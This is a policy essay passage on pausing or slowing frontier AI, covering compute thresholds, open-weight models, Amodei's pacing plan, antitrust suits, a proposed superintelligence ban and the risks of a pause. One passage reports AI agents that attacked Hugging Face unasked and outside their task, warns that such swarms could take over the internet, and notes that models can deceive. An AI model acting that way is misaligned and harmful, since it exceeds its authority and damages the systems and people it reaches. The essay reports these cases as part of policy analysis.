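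Controlling the methods themselves would require monitoring researchers rather than buildings. A government can do this to some extent at home, as it does with research on chemical weapons. But ensuring that no one anywhere was working on better algorithms would take a global surveillance system, which Carlsmith finds frightening in its own right.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download and run it. A threshold can stop a company from training such a model, but after its release nobody can recall the copies or stop users from retraining them.

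Open-weight models limit how long any restriction on commercial models is useful. Suppose American companies refuse to help with a dangerous kind of virology, and a Chinese laboratory nine months behind them publishes a model that can do the same work. The refusal has delayed access to that help by nine months, which may be long enough to prepare a vaccine or a better screening system. For a longer delay, the laboratories that publish open-weight models would have to agree to the restriction too.

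Companies and states have reasons to resist limits. Buterin sympathises with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere. He argues that if AI matters as much as the industrial revolution did, a small group in one country shouldn't decide who gets to be a "second-class, first-class and business-class citizen" in the new world. Open models are the simplest protection against the concentrated power that Carlsmith fears, but they are also the hardest to limit. One possible compromise would be to allow the publication of models below a certain ability and restrict only the strongest, but improvements in training would soon let many more developers reach that ability.

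### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, without stopping. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement). His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to and the attack was unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

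Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying the models' alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive and act on their own, so researchers could learn a lot from an extra year or two.

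In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As Parekh describes it, companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a new model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both training and release. The law would also require the embedded evaluators and forbid models whose safety had not kept pace with their abilities. The newest idea is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much better model to improve the next one.

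Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary 14-day wait absurd. If six more generations of models lead to a system nobody can control, the waits add up to 84 days. On the same assumption, the proposed law would add a far longer delay of 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year Amodei wants. The true delay would be shorter in either case, because people and older models would keep working on new methods during the wait.

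Häggström also argues that a company on track to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. Amodei argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build AI first and would sacrifice great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Do the leading companies gain from a slowdown?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A rule that keeps every company in its current place benefits the leader, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down.

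Amodei's rules would apply only to companies near the frontier, so they would do little to keep small competitors out. They would do more to protect Anthropic from its largest rivals, and the tighter export controls he wants would hold back Chinese ones. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% when the November plan came out, which suggests investors didn't expect it to ruin the company. These benefits to Anthropic don't make the rules bad for safety, but they are a reason to have someone else write the rules and to let outsiders check how they work.

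American competition law also makes it harder for companies to agree on limits. The law forbids most agreements between rivals to make less of a product, because they usually raise prices, and a court may see an agreement to improve AI more slowly in much the same way. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

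The subscribers would normally have to show an actual agreement, because rivals can legally hold the same opinion. Even so, the suit could make executives more reluctant to say that they would stop if others did, and cooperation in a stag hunt depends on that reassurance. A law requiring all the companies to slow down would remove most of the problem, because they would be following a rule rather than making a deal with each other.

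### Bans on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September, would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to build or deploy a superintelligence. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the bill's two definitions of superintelligence: a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and a system capable of planning and bringing about humanity's destruction or loss of power.

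Developers would also have to stop work on models trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build advanced AI. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty." The United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence in other countries. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to hold AI companies to their past promises to stop if safety fell behind.

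Some employees of those companies support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). But the bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. It bans any system with even one of six "precursors" of superintelligence, which include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to hack into computers by getting round restrictions. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can do both. The ban covers possessing such a system as well as developing it, and people could go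 to prison for breaking the law recklessly, not only on purpose.

Schlangen is right about the wording, by the sponsors' own account. They might answer that they want to stop any model able to automate AI research, but then the law would ban the leading products of 2026, and they should defend it as such a ban. A narrower bill could set a measured level of automation as its threshold and exempt ordinary users. As with all such definitions, though, lawmakers would have to ban an earlier system to prevent a superintelligence, and that system may already be useful to millions of people. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, and thought it might win some Republican support.

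A national ban would leave other countries free to continue. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, have therefore urged a treaty against superintelligence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun compared the idea to banning jet engines in 1920.

A ban on jet aircraft in 1920, 19 years before the first one flew, would have prevented cheap long-distance travel to avoid dangers that nobody could yet describe. Engineers later made jets very safe by studying crashes. This comparison is a good argument against rules written long before a technology exists. It is weaker if superintelligence is only a few years away, since researchers can already study dangerous behaviour in the systems that lead up to it. The comparison is also weaker because engineers could learn from crashes that each killed only people on or near one aircraft, whereas supporters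 of a treaty fear an accident that would kill everyone.

### How a pause can misfire

Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could do more harm than good. They fall into five groups: bad timing, displacement, cheating, overhang and permanence.

Governments could pause AI development too late, after a dangerous system already exists. But if they pause too early, researchers will have only weak models to study, and the public may lose patience before dangerous ones arrive. The best reply is to prepare the means of stopping now and decide later when to use them, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". He prefers a series of checks, with a new decision before each stage of development, to relying on a single long pause.

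Displacement, in which work moves to less careful companies or countries, is a serious objection to a pause by one company. It is a weaker objection to a pause by every country that can make or buy large numbers of advanced chips, because a developer who moved abroad would still need those chips. But if only democracies obeyed the pause, they could lose ground to authoritarian rivals, and Carlsmith thinks some supporters of a pause have been too unwilling to admit this.

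Some countries might cheat, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons, and algorithms are even easier to hide than microbes. But a cheater would also need time to catch up with the leader. At Ho and colleagues' central rate of algorithmic progress, a secret project with 1% of the leader's computation would need more than four years, so a two-year pause could succeed even if someone cheated throughout. A secret project with a hidden data centre holding half as many chips as the leader has would need only 8 months, so inspectors should look for large sites first.

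An overhang is progress in chips or methods that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for three years while research on methods continues. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8 months, methods would become about 23 times as efficient in that time. If companies also have four times as many chips by then, the first run after the pause could be equivalent to a run about 90 times as large as the last one before it. Researchers would have no experience with any of the systems in between.

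Governments can prevent most of that jump by raising the limit in steps and testing the new models at each one. They could also restrict chip production during the pause. Some overhang would probably remain, but safety researchers would have had three more years to prepare for it.

Finally, a temporary pause might never end. Officials who would be blamed for a disaster may keep asking for more proof, and the world would lose whatever a safe superintelligence could have provided. A fixed expiry date and a clear test for continuing both help. Carlsmith estimates that each further year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts the survival of humanity or the deaths of people now alive. Once another year of research would lower the risk by less than that, the pause should end, even without a formal proof of safety.

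Better methods would also make a permanent worldwide pause very hard to maintain, because building a dangerous system would take less and less computation. But the pause could become permanent for the countries that obey it while others continue developing AI.
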